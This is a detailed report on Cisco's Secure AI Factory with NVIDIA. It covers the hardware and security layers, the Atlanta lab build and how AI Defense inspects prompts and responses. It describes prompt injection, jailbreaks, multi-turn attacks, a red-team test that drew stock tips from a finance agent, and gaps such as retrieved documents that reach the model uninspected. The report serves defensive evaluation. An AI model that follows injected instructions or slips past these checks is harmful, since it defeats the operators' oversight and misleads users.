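# Cisco Secure AI Factory with NVIDIA and its AI Defense integration

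## What the Secure AI Factory consists of and how it developed

Cisco Secure AI Factory with NVIDIA is a reference design for company data centres that run artificial intelligence on NVIDIA hardware and software, with Cisco's security products built in. A reference design specifies which servers, switches, storage systems and programs work together, and the arrangement in which the vendors have tested them. Cisco, the American networking company, announced the design in March 2025 with NVIDIA, the leading maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Both companies use "AI factory" to mean a data centre built for that work.

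Cisco calls the Secure AI Factory a "modular reference design" in its FAQ, last updated on October 12, 2026. Buyers can't purchase it as a single appliance, so Cisco refers them to its sales staff for a list of parts matched to their needs. Several companies provide the parts and support. For the largest version, Cisco (2026) sorts incoming support requests and passes each to the vendor responsible for the component.

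### Components

Cisco (2025) listed four groups of components when it launched the design on March 18, 2025. Cisco's UCS servers, built on NVIDIA's HGX and MGX designs for multi-GPU servers, provide the computing power. Cisco's Nexus switches connect the servers, and buyers can choose switches with either Cisco's own Silicon One chip or a chip from Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet networking platform. Partner companies supply the storage. The fourth group is NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a paid software suite for building and running AI applications.

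In an FAQ from the same month, Cisco (2025) listed three parts of the NVIDIA suite: NeMo, a set of tools for building and adapting models; NIM, a container that packages a model so that applications can call it over a standard interface; and Blueprints, ready-made application designs. The servers also carry NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs), processors on the network card that can take over networking and security tasks from the main processor.

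Cisco divides its security products among three layers. For the infrastructure, it supplies Hybrid Mesh Firewall, which applies one security policy across switches, conventional firewalls and software agents on servers. For the workloads, meaning the programs that run on those servers, it supplies Hypershield, sold as part of Hybrid Mesh Firewall. Hypershield monitors which processes start, which files they open and which network connections they make, and it can restrict all three. Cisco intends this to stop intruders from moving between machines and to shield known software flaws that have not yet been patched.

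AI Defense covers the application layer. It tests AI models for weaknesses before they are deployed and inspects their prompts and responses while they are in use. One of the threats it targets is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's.

Cisco has since widened the choice at nearly every level:

| Part of the design | At launch, March 2025 | In Cisco's FAQ, October 2026 |
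|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cisco UCS servers based on NVIDIA HGX and MGX | Cisco servers with NVIDIA RTX PRO GPUs; Supermicro racks and HGX or MGX servers; Cisco Unified Edge for local sites |
| Network chips | Silicon One or Spectrum-X | Silicon One or Spectrum-X |
| Storage | Pure Storage, Hitachi Vantara, NetApp, VAST Data | The same four, plus Nutanix |
| AI software | NVIDIA AI Enterprise | NVIDIA AI Enterprise, Red Hat AI Factory or Nutanix Enterprise AI |
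| Security | Hybrid Mesh Firewall with Hypershield; AI Defense | Hybrid Mesh Firewall with Isovalent, Secure Firewall and Live Protect; AI Defense; Splunk Enterprise Security |

In 2025, Cisco said Hypershield would block an intruder's movement and shield unpatched flaws. In its 2026 FAQ, Cisco assigns that role, in nearly the same words, to Isovalent, its software for connecting and securing containers. Cisco also now lists the dense HGX servers, which handle the heavy computing, under the name of another manufacturer, Supermicro, and lists its own rack and modular servers only with the RTX PRO line of GPUs.

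### Purchase options

Cisco launched the design in two versions. The ready-to-deploy version is a fixed combination of Cisco servers, Cisco 6000 series switches, and VAST Data storage software running on Cisco hardware. Nexus Hyperfabric AI, a cloud service, handles network design, deployment and monitoring. In the build-your-own version, customers choose servers, switches and storage from the lists above. They can keep equipment they already own and manage the network from their own premises with Nexus Dashboard software.

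Most enterprise deployments start from AI PODs, Cisco's pre-validated bundles of servers, networking and software. Workload PODs train, adapt or run models and come in a range of sizes, while services PODs provide shared functions such as security and data handling to several workload PODs. The bundles are based on Cisco Validated Designs, which are configurations that Cisco has tested and published.

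By October 2026 Cisco listed three options, because it had split the build-your-own option in two. A customer can choose a modular stack that follows a validated design, choose the cloud-managed package, or buy the products individually and integrate them, alone or with paid help. The last option makes the customer responsible for the integration work that the reference design is meant to remove.

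### Origins of AI Defense

AI Defense is older than the Secure AI Factory. Cisco acquired the technology behind AI Defense by buying Robust Intelligence, a startup whose platform tested AI models for flaws and protected them in operation. Cisco had already invested in the company when it announced the acquisition in August 2024 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). The deal closed on September 24, 2024.

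Cisco explained its reasons in *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). It wanted to add Robust Intelligence's checks to the security and networking products that its customers' data already passed through. Customers could then protect their AI traffic without rerouting it, and Cisco would see all of it.

Cisco (2025) unveiled AI Defense on January 15, 2025, and set its release for March. Cisco did not mention Robust Intelligence in the launch announcement, but the product's functions closely match those it had acquired with that company. AI Defense runs automated attacks on a model to find its weak points, then applies guardrails (checks that can block or change a model's input or output) while the application runs. Cisco also added tools to address employees' unauthorized use of outside AI services. When the Secure AI Factory appeared two months later, AI Defense was therefore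 a new Cisco product with technology that another company had developed.

### Development since 2025

The partnership began on February 25, 2025, when Cisco (2025) announced plans to build switches around NVIDIA's Spectrum chips and said NVIDIA would include Silicon One in its Spectrum-X platform. Cisco promised the necessary updates to its Silicon One products for mid-2025 but gave no date for the Spectrum-based switches. The first of these switches, the N9100, followed in October, and in March 2026 Cisco described it as generally available.

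At the March 2025 launch, the combined product did not yet exist, but many of its components were already on sale. The two companies had also validated network and server designs for one generation of NVIDIA hardware, the HGX H200. Cisco expected to sell complete solutions before the end of 2025, though its FAQ from the same month described the timelines as still "being worked out". Three integrations between the companies' products were also still planned: Hypershield on BlueField-3 DPUs, Hypershield with NVIDIA's AppShield threat detection, and AI Defense with NVIDIA AI Enterprise.

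In a notice at the end of both releases, Cisco offers all unfinished products on a "when-and-if-available basis" and reserves the right, for itself and its partners, to change the dates. Where the releases use "will", Cisco is therefore describing plans it has not committed to.

In June 2025, NVIDIA added AI Defense and Hypershield to its validated design for enterprise AI factories, Hecht reported in *Cisco and NVIDIA Advance Security for Enterprise AI Factories* on NVIDIA's blog. Cisco's detection models could now run as NIM containers on the same NVIDIA platform as the applications they protect. The DPU connection was not yet available but was due "soon".

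On September 4, 2025, Cisco began taking orders for a fuller package that combines AI PODs with VAST Data's InsightEngine (Cisco, 2025). The bundle speeds up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches documents from a database and adds them to the user's prompt before the model answers. Cisco described the gain as "minutes to seconds" but published no measurements with the claim.

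Cisco acted on several of its launch promises on October 28, 2025. It announced that AI Defense now worked with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling what goes into and comes out of a language model (Cisco, 2025). This was the first result of the promised integration with NVIDIA AI Enterprise. In the same update to the AI POD-based design, Cisco opened orders for an on-premises version of the AI Defense data plane, the part that handles traffic. Seven months earlier it had described AI Defense as a cloud service, which is a drawback for companies that want to keep their prompts on site. Servers with NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs also became available to order. With these additions and the September bundles, Cisco met its end-of-2025 date for at least a good part of the design.

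On March 16, 2026, Cisco extended the design beyond central data centres to hospitals, warehouses and factories, where it expects companies to run models close to their data (Cisco, 2026). It also focused the security products more on agents, AI systems that take actions and call other software on their own. Cisco had prepared for this in February with what it called the biggest expansion of AI Defense since its launch.

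The March release mixes current and future capabilities more than the earlier releases do. Cisco announced support for a smaller NVIDIA GPU suited to local sites and said it was "today" extending the long-awaited firewall enforcement to BlueField DPUs. It said it "will" support OpenShell, NVIDIA's environment for running agents. The disclaimer is also stronger than before, as Cisco now refuses any liability for late delivery or failure to deliver. Because the disclaimer covers "many" of the products without naming them, it is unclear from the release whether customers could turn on DPU enforcement that day.

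On August 25, 2026, Cisco (2026) expanded the Secure AI Factory to larger systems by adding NVIDIA's NVL72 through Supermicro. In an NVL72 system, a whole rack of GPUs works as one machine for jobs such as training models with a trillion parameters. Such a rack can draw more than 200 kilowatts, so it needs liquid cooling. The intended buyers include "neoclouds", which rent out GPU capacity, and sovereign clouds, which keep a country's data under its own control. Cisco planned to open orders through its resellers in October 2026 and to provide tools for managing the new servers in the last quarter of the year.

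The October 2026 FAQ lists the Supermicro systems among the supported options and describes the Secure AI Factory as available. Another sales route is through Equinix, a data centre operator that plans to let its customers deploy the design at its sites worldwide, according to Telecompaper's *Equinix procures Cisco's Secure AI Factory with Nvidia*.

### Commercial motives and dependence on NVIDIA

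When Cisco entered this market, its rivals Dell, HPE and Lenovo also sold NVIDIA systems and had their own AI factory partnerships. Cisco chose security to set itself apart, according to Techzine's *Cisco and Nvidia lower the barrier to secure full stack AI infrastructure*, and AI Defense became central to that pitch. Cisco's other selling point is the choice of network chip. Under the February 2025 agreement, Silicon One would be the only partner chip in NVIDIA's Spectrum-X platform, so Cisco could sell its own silicon into data centres that standardise on NVIDIA's network.

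The Supermicro deal follows the same reasoning. Will Eatherton, a Cisco senior vice president, described the added servers as a range of systems that Cisco can "wrap around" with its sales support and software (Gayton, 2026, *Cisco and Nvidia take AI factories from rack to runtime*). Cisco does not need to build the most powerful servers itself as long as it sells the network, security and services that go with them.

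NVIDIA gains access to Cisco's customers. In February 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Cisco's "enterprise platforms and global reach" as a way to build NVIDIA infrastructure around the world. The two companies also compete, since NVIDIA sells its own networking equipment. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, played this down in Axios' *Cisco expands Nvidia partnership for AI data center boom* (2026), saying that the areas where the companies compete are small compared with those where they complement each other.

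Cisco's results do not make clear how much the Secure AI Factory earns. In November 2026, the company reported that quarterly revenue had risen 24% and networking revenue 43%, according to *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* (Narcisi, 2026). *Cisco Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as First-Quarter Revenue Rises 24%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the forecast of $9 billion in AI infrastructure revenue for the fiscal year refers to hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies. Cisco designed the Secure AI Factory for enterprises instead.

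Buyers commit themselves to NVIDIA. NAND Research's *Cisco* (2026) warns that the two companies designed the architecture so closely together that customers who may want another maker's GPUs should first check whether their configurations and working routines would carry over. The October 2026 parts list offers a choice of five storage suppliers and three software suites, but every computing option runs on NVIDIA GPUs.

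NAND Research is more sceptical about deployment speed. In March 2026 Cisco said the design cuts deployment "from months to weeks", but the firm's analysts said nobody had independently validated the claim. They wrote that actual times will depend on how ready the customer is and how much its existing equipment differs from the reference design. The firm is otherwise favourable to the product, and it discloses that it does paid work for technology companies, possibly including those it writes about.

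Cisco repeated the months-to-weeks figure in August, this time for a new service that checks a finished installation against the reference design. Customers receive a report with their validated configuration and test results. The report can show that a cluster performs as planned, but showing that the design saved months would require a comparison with similar projects built without it.

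## How servers, networks and workloads are protected

Cisco (2026) documented one complete Secure AI Factory, the Atlanta build, in a case study dated August 31, 2026. Cisco assembled it in a laboratory and describes it as "a lab-validated design, not a fully hardened production deployment". The case study is unusually informative for a vendor's own account because Cisco separates the controls it tested from those it only installed or still plans to add.

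### The Atlanta build

The build has ten Cisco UCS servers in two clusters. A cluster is a group of servers that Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers, manages as a single system. Cisco used OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Each cluster has three servers for management software and two for AI models. Each model server holds four NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, so the build has 16 in total.

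One cluster runs a RAG application and four of the build's five models. Three generate text: the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and Nemotron Nano 12B. The fourth, GTE Qwen2 7B, converts text into numbers so that the application can search documents by meaning. The larger Llama model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, so it uses two of the 96-gigabyte GPUs.

The other cluster runs AI Defense and the fifth model, Gemma 3 4B, which AI Defense uses to judge prompts and responses. It also runs smaller classifiers and two NVIDIA containers for content safety and jailbreak detection. Cisco does not count these among the five models.

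Cisco says the separation keeps AI Defense's models from competing with the application's models for GPU memory and sends traffic between the clusters through a point where Cisco can inspect it. The arrangement is expensive at this scale because half the GPUs are in a cluster that is not used to answer user questions. Cisco does not report how busy those eight GPUs were, so a buyer cannot work out from the Atlanta example how much hardware AI Defense needs.

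Nexus switches carry each cluster's data traffic on a separate virtual network. When Cisco checked the network, all six switches matched their intended configuration and the links between them were up. Cisco says the clusters share no subnet (a block of network addresses), but its table of cluster settings gives the servers of both clusters the same address range. Cisco does not explain the discrepancy.

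### Network rules based on identity

Firewall rules usually use IP addresses. That works poorly in Kubernetes, which may restart a pod (one or more containers that run together) on another server with a new address. Cilium, Isovalent's networking software, uses identities instead. Administrators label each pod with facts such as its application and role, and Cilium computes a numeric security identity from those labels. Rules written for identities still apply after a pod moves. According to Cisco, the Cilium policies in this design contain no IP addresses.

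Each AI application runs in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, where a default-deny policy blocks all incoming and outgoing connections. Administrators then permit the connections the application needs. In Cisco's example, a chatbot can look up addresses in the cluster's directory service and send requests to one function of the LLM gateway, the shared service through which all applications call language models, but it cannot reach the gateway's administrative functions. A companion tool, Hubble, records each connection and the policy that allowed or blocked it.

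Cilium identifies pods by their labels, so anyone who can create a pod with a trusted label also gains that label's permissions. Cilium's rules therefore depend on OpenShift's controls over who can create what in the cluster.

Cilium also controls which services outside users can reach. It announces a service's address to the switches only while that service is running, so administrators do not have to maintain a separate list on the network. Cisco tested this function and lists it as validated.

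### Monitoring inside the Linux kernel

Cilium and Hubble cannot detect an attack that never uses the network, such as a process that writes a malicious file to disk and then exits. To detect these attacks, Cisco uses Tetragon, another Isovalent tool. Tetragon works inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program, open a file or make a connection. Tetragon attaches small monitoring programs to those operations through eBPF, a Linux feature for running added code safely in the kernel.

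A Tetragon policy specifies which operations to look for and how to respond. Tetragon can report an operation, or it can kill the process responsible before the operation finishes. In one of Cisco's examples, it kills any process in the chatbot's namespace that reads a password file or the token a pod uses to log in to Kubernetes. Some legitimate programs also need that token, so a rule this strict could stop a working application.

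Cisco starts with ready-made policies that report signs of intrusion but don't act on them. These signs include programs running from temporary folders, changes to login keys and attempts to break out of a container. On the application cluster, the policies for program starts and file operations were reporting continuously, and the file policy alone produced about 20,000 events a day. Cisco was still confirming that the remaining policies were active. Its engineers had demonstrated the kill function but had not yet collected formal evidence, so Cisco lists it as implemented but not validated. Tetragon covers only the servers it runs on, and Cisco installed it on the worker servers, which run the applications and models.

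### How Hypershield relates to Cilium and Tetragon

Cisco chose Hypershield to protect workloads when it launched the Secure AI Factory. The Atlanta case study doesn't mention Hypershield, although Cilium and Tetragon perform many of the same functions.

The products overlap because they share technology. In slides for its Cisco Live conference, Cisco (2025) called Tetragon a "Core OSS [open-source software] component of Isovalent Enterprise & Hypershield". Hypershield's January 2025 data sheet describes an agent that, like Tetragon, uses eBPF to monitor and restrict programs (Cisco, 2025). Besides shielding unpatched software, Hypershield automatically groups workloads by behaviour and can test a new policy on a copy of live traffic before applying it.

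Cisco treats Hypershield and the Isovalent tools as separate products. Cisco (2025) lists Hypershield and Tetragon separately in a chart of Hybrid Mesh Firewall's parts. *Accelerate Delivery of Trusted AI Apps*, a Cisco presentation (Lec Streitz and Duarte, 2026), also lists them separately, but uses "Hypershield / Isovalent" when describing the rules for containers.

The Atlanta build is therefore evidence about the kernel technology both products share, but not about Hypershield's automatic grouping or its protection of unpatched software.

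### The forced route through the LLM gateway

Cisco's design allows applications to reach a model only through the LLM gateway, where AI Defense checks both the prompt and the response. A default-deny policy drops direct connections to NIM containers, which could otherwise bypass this inspection. Developers whose applications already use the gateway need not change any code.

Cisco argues that neither Cilium nor AI Defense is enough alone. Cilium can recognise a request to the gateway's chat function, but it cannot distinguish a prompt for a summary from one telling the model to ignore its instructions. AI Defense can, but it offers no protection if an application can bypass it.

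The argument holds only if applications cannot avoid the forced route, and Cisco has not tested this. It did define a suitable test, in which a pod in a new namespace tries to call a NIM container and Cilium should block the call until an administrator permits it. Cisco still writes that a misconfigured or compromised application cannot bypass inspection. The policy it published is also only an illustration. It permits traffic to a gateway in a namespace called "llm-gateway", while Cisco's description of the build places the gateway in AI Defense's namespace.

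### Five trust boundaries

Cisco describes Atlanta's defences as five nested trust boundaries, each with its own controls. In the full design, an intruder who took over a pod would have to cross all five to send data to the internet. By August 2026 Cisco had deployed the inner three.

| Boundary, from the outside in | Main controls | State in the Atlanta build |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise edge | Cisco Secure Firewall | On the roadmap; firewall racked but unconfigured |
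| AI factory perimeter | Traffic rules at the edge of the switch network | On the roadmap; temporary bypass in place |
| OpenShift cluster | Limits on who may create or change what | Deployed |
| Namespace | Cilium's default-deny policies | Deployed; blocking not tested |
| Pod or service identity | Cilium identities, Tetragon, AI Defense | Deployed; some Tetragon policies unconfirmed |

Cisco is inconsistent about the status of the AI factory perimeter. It lists the perimeter as "Standalone" in one table, without explaining the term, and as a roadmap item everywhere else.

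An intruder in Atlanta would face three boundaries. The cluster boundary governs changes to the cluster, and AI Defense inspects only prompts and responses, so stopping data from leaving over an ordinary connection to an outside server depends mainly on Cilium's default-deny rules. Cisco has not run the negative tests for those rules, which attempt forbidden connections and check that they fail. The tests it had planned included the call to a NIM container and an attempt to move from one workload to another.

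Each cluster has three management servers so that it can survive the loss of one, and the network has duplicate switches at most points. Cisco did not run failure tests, such as shutting down a server or disconnecting a cable, to check that the system keeps working. The edge firewall and the Splunk system that analyses security events have no backup. Cisco also did not examine how AI Defense's on-site components handle failures, although every model call depends on them.

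Cisco ran no load tests, so it presents its advice on expanding the system as design guidance and not as a measured result.

### Firewalls on BlueField DPUs

Security software that runs on an AI server takes processing power from the AI workloads, and a tenant who controls the server may be able to tamper with the software. Cisco therefore moves the firewall to the BlueField DPU on the server's network card. According to a Cisco blog post, software on the server collects the names and labels of workloads from Kubernetes, Hybrid Mesh Firewall turns them into rules, and the DPU applies the rules to traffic entering and leaving the server. Cisco says this works at 400 gigabits per second.

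The DPU runs a self-contained Hypershield firewall, according to Tech Field Day, which hosts vendors' technical presentations and summarized a Cisco talk. Operators can start by only recording traffic, use the records to map which applications communicate, and then turn on blocking. Cisco aims this mainly at neoclouds, because their customers share GPU infrastructure and need strict separation. Cisco's smart switches also have built-in firewalls, but they cannot handle the traffic of NVIDIA's newer systems.

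When Cisco introduced Hypershield, it already listed DPUs as a future place to enforce rules, according to Forrester's *Adoption Of Cisco’s Hypershield Will Depend On AI And Security Tooling Coexistence*. For BlueField DPUs, the stated timing then changed from "in the future" in Cisco's March 2025 launch release to "soon" in Hecht's June post and "today" in Cisco's March 2026 announcement.

In its blog post, Cisco scheduled controlled availability, a limited release through its account representatives, for the third quarter of 2026 and general availability for the fourth.

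As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Cisco has kept to this schedule. Cisco did not mention the DPU firewall when it expanded the Secure AI Factory in August. The Atlanta servers contain BlueField-3 cards, but Cisco used them only as network adapters and reports no firewall test on them. Cisco gave no measurements with its March claim of "zero performance trade-off."

Albertson (2026) reports in *AI networking adds security* that NVIDIA has begun building its own security functions on BlueField-4, the next generation of the chip. These functions include monitoring and isolating AI agents, so Cisco's firewall may have to compete with its partner's products.

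### Combining events in Splunk

Each security tool in Atlanta records only part of what happens, so Cisco brings the records together in Splunk, its data-analysis software. A collector adds the same details to every record, including the names of the pod, its namespace and its server. Analysts can then compare a security event with the pod's performance data from the same moment.

Splunk Enterprise Security converts records from different tools to a common format and searches them for suspicious patterns. One of Cisco's sample searches looks for a source with at least five blocked prompt injections in five minutes. The searches that Cisco enabled in Atlanta add points to the risk score of a user or machine, and Splunk alerts analysts only when the total passes a threshold. Cisco illustrates the scoring with a fictional user and a threshold of 100:

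| Time | Event | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Login from a new location | 10 | 10 |
| 13:42 | Unusual access to stored secrets | 25 | 35 |
| 15:08 | Three blocked prompt injections | 30 | 65 |
| 16:30 | Abnormal volume of database records | 50 | 115 |

No single event in this example would trigger an alert on its own. Without the 30 points from AI Defense, the total would be 85, too low to alert the analysts. Removing only the unusual login would leave 105 points, which is still enough. Whether an alert is sent therefore depends heavily on the points and threshold that administrators choose, and Cisco has not yet fully documented the values it used in Atlanta.

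Tetragon and Hubble sent Splunk about 130,000 to 160,000 runtime events a day from the application cluster. The one search that uses AI Defense events fired seven times in the dashboard's 90-day view. The two figures are not comparable because the first includes routine activity such as program starts. Cisco attributes the low number of firings partly to a default setting that makes AI Defense log only what it blocks. Cisco does not report how many attacks the system faced in that period, so the seven firings do not show how many AI Defense missed.

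Cisco enabled eleven searches, ten of them for Isovalent events. Eight had added points to a risk score, and live events had produced alerts, so the path from detection to alert works. The number of false alarms is unknown because Cisco's staff opened only three investigations and left most alerts unreviewed.

Prompts must pass through the gateway. If the gateway does not forward the original sender's identity, Splunk attributes every blocked prompt to the gateway, and the risk scores no longer identify the user responsible. Cisco tells installers to check for this.

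Splunk also lacked the capacity to take in all the runtime logs, so Cisco left out those from the AI Defense cluster, which inspects everyone's prompts. Splunk still received AI Defense's verdicts on prompts, but if an intruder had broken into the cluster, Tetragon's record of it would not have reached the analysts.

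## How AI Defense inspects prompts and responses

AI Defense attacks a model with test prompts before deployment and inspects the model's traffic once an application is running. The Atlanta case study calls the attack tests "validation", while Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide*, last updated in November 2026, calls them "AI Red Teaming".

### Attack tests before deployment

To start a test, a user enters the model's web address, a request template and the location of the answer in the reply. AI Defense sends attack prompts to that address and grades the answers. Cisco (2026) describes this procedure in its reference architecture for AI Defense on AI PODs. Because the test needs only the model's normal interface, it works on a model in the customer's own data centre or a public one in the cloud.

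Cisco (2026) counts more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories in its AI Defense data sheet, including at least 45 prompt injection techniques, 30 categories of private data, 20 security targets and 50 categories of unsafe content. AI Defense produces a report that maps its findings to public catalogues of AI risks, such as the Top 10 for language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. It can also generate guardrails for the weaknesses it finds in a particular model.

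*Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, Cisco, 2026) calls these standard tests because they check for problems that almost any AI application could have. Adaptive tests check for problems specific to one application. The user describes the unwanted behaviour in plain language, and AI Defense studies the target, devises attacks and changes tactics based on the replies. Cisco announced adaptive tests for both single-message and multi-message attacks in February 2026.

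Cisco gives the example of a financial company whose AI agent must not offer investment advice. The simulated attacker obtained stock tips in a two-turn conversation. The company can then describe the problem to Policy Studio, a tool that asks follow-up questions and builds a custom guardrail from the answers.

### One request from prompt to answer

For the shared LLM gateway in Atlanta, Cisco uses LiteLLM, a program that makes different models available at a single address. A question to the RAG application goes through these steps:

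1. The gateway sends the user's prompt to the Inspection API, an AI Defense interface that accepts text and returns a verdict.
2. If the verdict is to block, the gateway returns a generic refusal and the prompt goes no further.
3. If the prompt passes, the RAG application searches a database for related documents, ranks them and adds the best ones to the prompt.
4. The language model writes an answer.
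5. The gateway sends the answer to the Inspection API, then delivers, alters or withholds it according to the verdict.

The AI Defense policy engine, which Cisco calls the firewall, decides whether a prompt or response breaks the customer's rules. It uses results from detectors in the same cluster: classifiers that sort text into categories, the Gemma 3 4B judge model, and the two NVIDIA NIM containers for content safety and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). AI Defense enforces security rules first, then privacy rules, then safety rules, according to a Cisco post about deployment on different clouds. Cisco does not explain how the policy engine resolves conflicting results from the detectors.

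### Guardrail categories and modes

Customers write a policy for each application in Cisco's cloud console. They choose from six categories of guardrail:

| Category | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that tries to override the application's instructions |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Personal data, credentials or internal system details in a response |
| Insecure output handling | Program code in a response that another system might run |
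| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Attempts to switch off a model's safety training |
| Toxicity and harmful content | Profanity, hate speech and harassment |
| Excessive token consumption | Unusually long exchanges that could overload the model or run up costs |

Each category has one of three modes. In monitor mode, AI Defense only logs a violation. In block mode, it refuses the prompt or response, and in rewrite mode, it changes the text and lets it continue. A customer could start with monitor mode to find false alarms before they affect users. When Cisco published its reference architecture in March 2026, the policy setup offered only English.

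### Three ways to connect an application

Cisco supports three connections, which differ in how much the application has to change and in which program stops unsafe content:

| Connection | Change to the application | What stops unsafe content | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application calls the Inspection API | New code | The application | Applications that need their own response to a verdict, such as a custom refusal |
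| The application sends its requests to AI Defense's proxy | A new model address in its settings | AI Defense | Applications whose code cannot change |
| The shared gateway calls the Inspection API | None | The gateway | Applications that already use the gateway |

An application that uses the Inspection API must call it twice for each model request, once for the prompt and once for the response. Cisco warns that the API never blocks anything itself, even if the policy contains blocking rules. The API evaluates only the text it receives, so if a developer leaves out the second call or ignores the verdict, an unsafe answer reaches the user.

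The proxy avoids this risk because it sits between the application and the model and blocks violations itself. But Cisco recommends the shared gateway, where one integration covers every application. The gateway also depends on the Inspection API, so operators must set up the gateway to act on the API's verdicts.

### Hybrid deployment

Cisco ran AI Defense in Atlanta as a hybrid. The data plane runs on the customer's premises, and the control plane, where administrators set policies and view results, runs in Cisco's cloud. Cisco says that only policies and event metadata pass between the two, which would let companies with strict data rules use the product.

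The data plane always opens the encrypted two-way connection to the control plane. In Atlanta, the data plane needed access to ten Cisco addresses. Seven are regional gateways, and the data plane normally uses one and keeps the others as backups. The remaining three supply software and updates.

Cisco's summary of results marks as "Validated" the claim that only policies and metadata leave. However, Cisco acknowledges that this phase of the project included no independent capture of outgoing traffic, so nobody has confirmed in this way that prompts stay inside. Because the connection is encrypted, a record of network destinations would not show whether prompts leave. Testers would have to examine the data before encryption or decrypt it.

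It is unclear exactly what counts as metadata. In its data sheet, Cisco advertises a dashboard with information about the prompts and responses that broke a rule. The dashboards run in Cisco's cloud, and Cisco does not explain what they show when prompts must stay on site. The cloud console also holds the reports from attack tests, so a description of a model's weaknesses leaves the site even if the prompts do not.

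Local inspection requires its own GPUs. Cisco's reference architecture offers three sizes:

| Size | NVIDIA L40S GPUs | Requests per second | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 16 | 200 | 40 |
| Large | 24 | 300 | 60 |

Every size works out to 12.5 requests per second per GPU. Cisco assumes an application sends five requests per second, each about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) long. Atlanta used a different GPU, so these figures don't apply directly to it. Cisco also doesn't state in the guide how much delay inspection adds to an answer.

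Cisco says customers can now run the same data plane on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A company with applications in several places could therefore apply one set of policies to all of them.

### Results of the six test cases

Cisco's test plan for AI Defense in Atlanta had six cases, one of which the hybrid deployment does not support:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
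| TC-01 | Single-message attack test before deployment | Pass |
| TC-02 | Attack test over several messages | Not applicable |
| TC-03 | Inspection API: a harmless prompt and a prompt injection | Pass, pass |
| TC-04 | Inspection API: clean text, text resembling a US Social Security number, text resembling credentials | Pass, pass, fail |
| TC-05 | Gateway: a prompt injection and text resembling a Social Security number | Pass, pass |
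| TC-06 | Gateway: an unsafe answer from a model | Pass, pass |

The pass for TC-01 means that the attack test finished and produced a risk report, not that the model resisted the attacks. Cisco does not report what weaknesses the test found.

AI Defense passed eight of the nine checks in the other four completed cases. These pass/fail checks cover only a few payloads, so they can't show what share of attacks AI Defense catches. A detector that missed half of all prompt injections would still have a one-in-four chance of catching two in a row. The checks also include too few harmless inputs to show how often AI Defense raises false alarms.

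Cisco publishes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate in the case study or the data sheet. Customers who want to measure missed attacks on their own traffic must first change the default logging setting.

The reported results also cover only some of the guardrails. They include prompt injection, sensitive data and one unspecified kind of unsafe answer, but not insecure output handling, excessive token consumption or the rewrite mode.

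It is also unclear whether Cisco tested the connection it recommends. Cisco defines the "Gateway" in these tests as AI Defense's own proxy, but elsewhere it cites TC-05 as evidence for the shared LLM gateway. If the tests used the proxy, they do not show that LiteLLM acts correctly on a verdict.

### Credentials, long conversations and retrieved documents

In the failed TC-04 check, AI Defense let through text formatted like a password and an API key, the secret code a program uses to log in to a service. Cisco also tested the same policy with a Social Security number. AI Defense blocked the number in both prompts and responses, which ruled out an inactive policy and one-way inspection as explanations for the failure.

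Cisco concluded that the active detectors cover personal data but not credentials, although its own description of the sensitive information category includes credentials. It proposes turning on a detector for secrets or adding a custom pattern for common key formats, then repeating the test. Cisco had not yet established whether AI Defense has a built-in detector for secrets, and says that if there is none, this should be recorded as a gap in the product.

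TC-02 concerns attacks that unfold over a conversation. An attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, a method Cisco calls common. As of August 2026, the hybrid deployment could not run adaptive tests for such attacks, although Cisco had written in March that customers could run validation there the same way as in the cloud version.

Cisco attributes the gap to a product limitation of the hybrid deployment. It puts the feature under "On the roadmap" but proposes no fix, gives no date and leaves the feature out of the detailed list of future work. Companies that choose the hybrid deployment to keep prompts on site therefore go without a test that Cisco announced for AI Defense in February.

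Run-time inspection may not make up for the missing test. Cisco describes AI Defense as evaluating one prompt at a time, with Splunk finding patterns across events. If AI Defense blocks no messages in a conversation, by default it sends Splunk no verdicts to analyse. The response check could still block the final answer.

The third gap affects RAG applications. AI Defense checks the user's prompt before the application adds the retrieved documents, so those documents reach the model uninspected. Someone who can plant a document in the database can use it to give the model instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. For a RAG request, AI Defense inspects only the user's prompt and the model's answer, although Cisco says its network rules guarantee that every model call is inspected.

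Cisco proposes inspecting the complete prompt after retrieval and screening documents when they enter the database. Both are still on the roadmap, and Cisco says that inspecting the complete prompt requires new integration work. Until then, the response check is the second line of defence. It can stop an answer that breaks a guardrail, but a planted document could, for example, make the model recommend the wrong supplier without breaking one, and the check would not stop that answer.

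### Protection for agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts through other software. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to its data sheet, Cisco has extended AI Defense to scan MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, for malicious code and other risks before an agent uses them. AI Defense also inspects the agent's tool calls at run time and can restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

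Cisco combines these checks with NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell. Cisco's *Enterprise Autonomous Agents* describes how the two products divide the work. OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated sandbox that starts with no permissions, and administrators then allow specific tools and network connections. It also keeps sensitive data local and anonymizes prompts sent to cloud models. AI Defense vets the tools and monitors how the agent uses them. NVIDIA compares the sandbox to a browser tab because OpenShell isolates each session and checks permissions before the agent acts.

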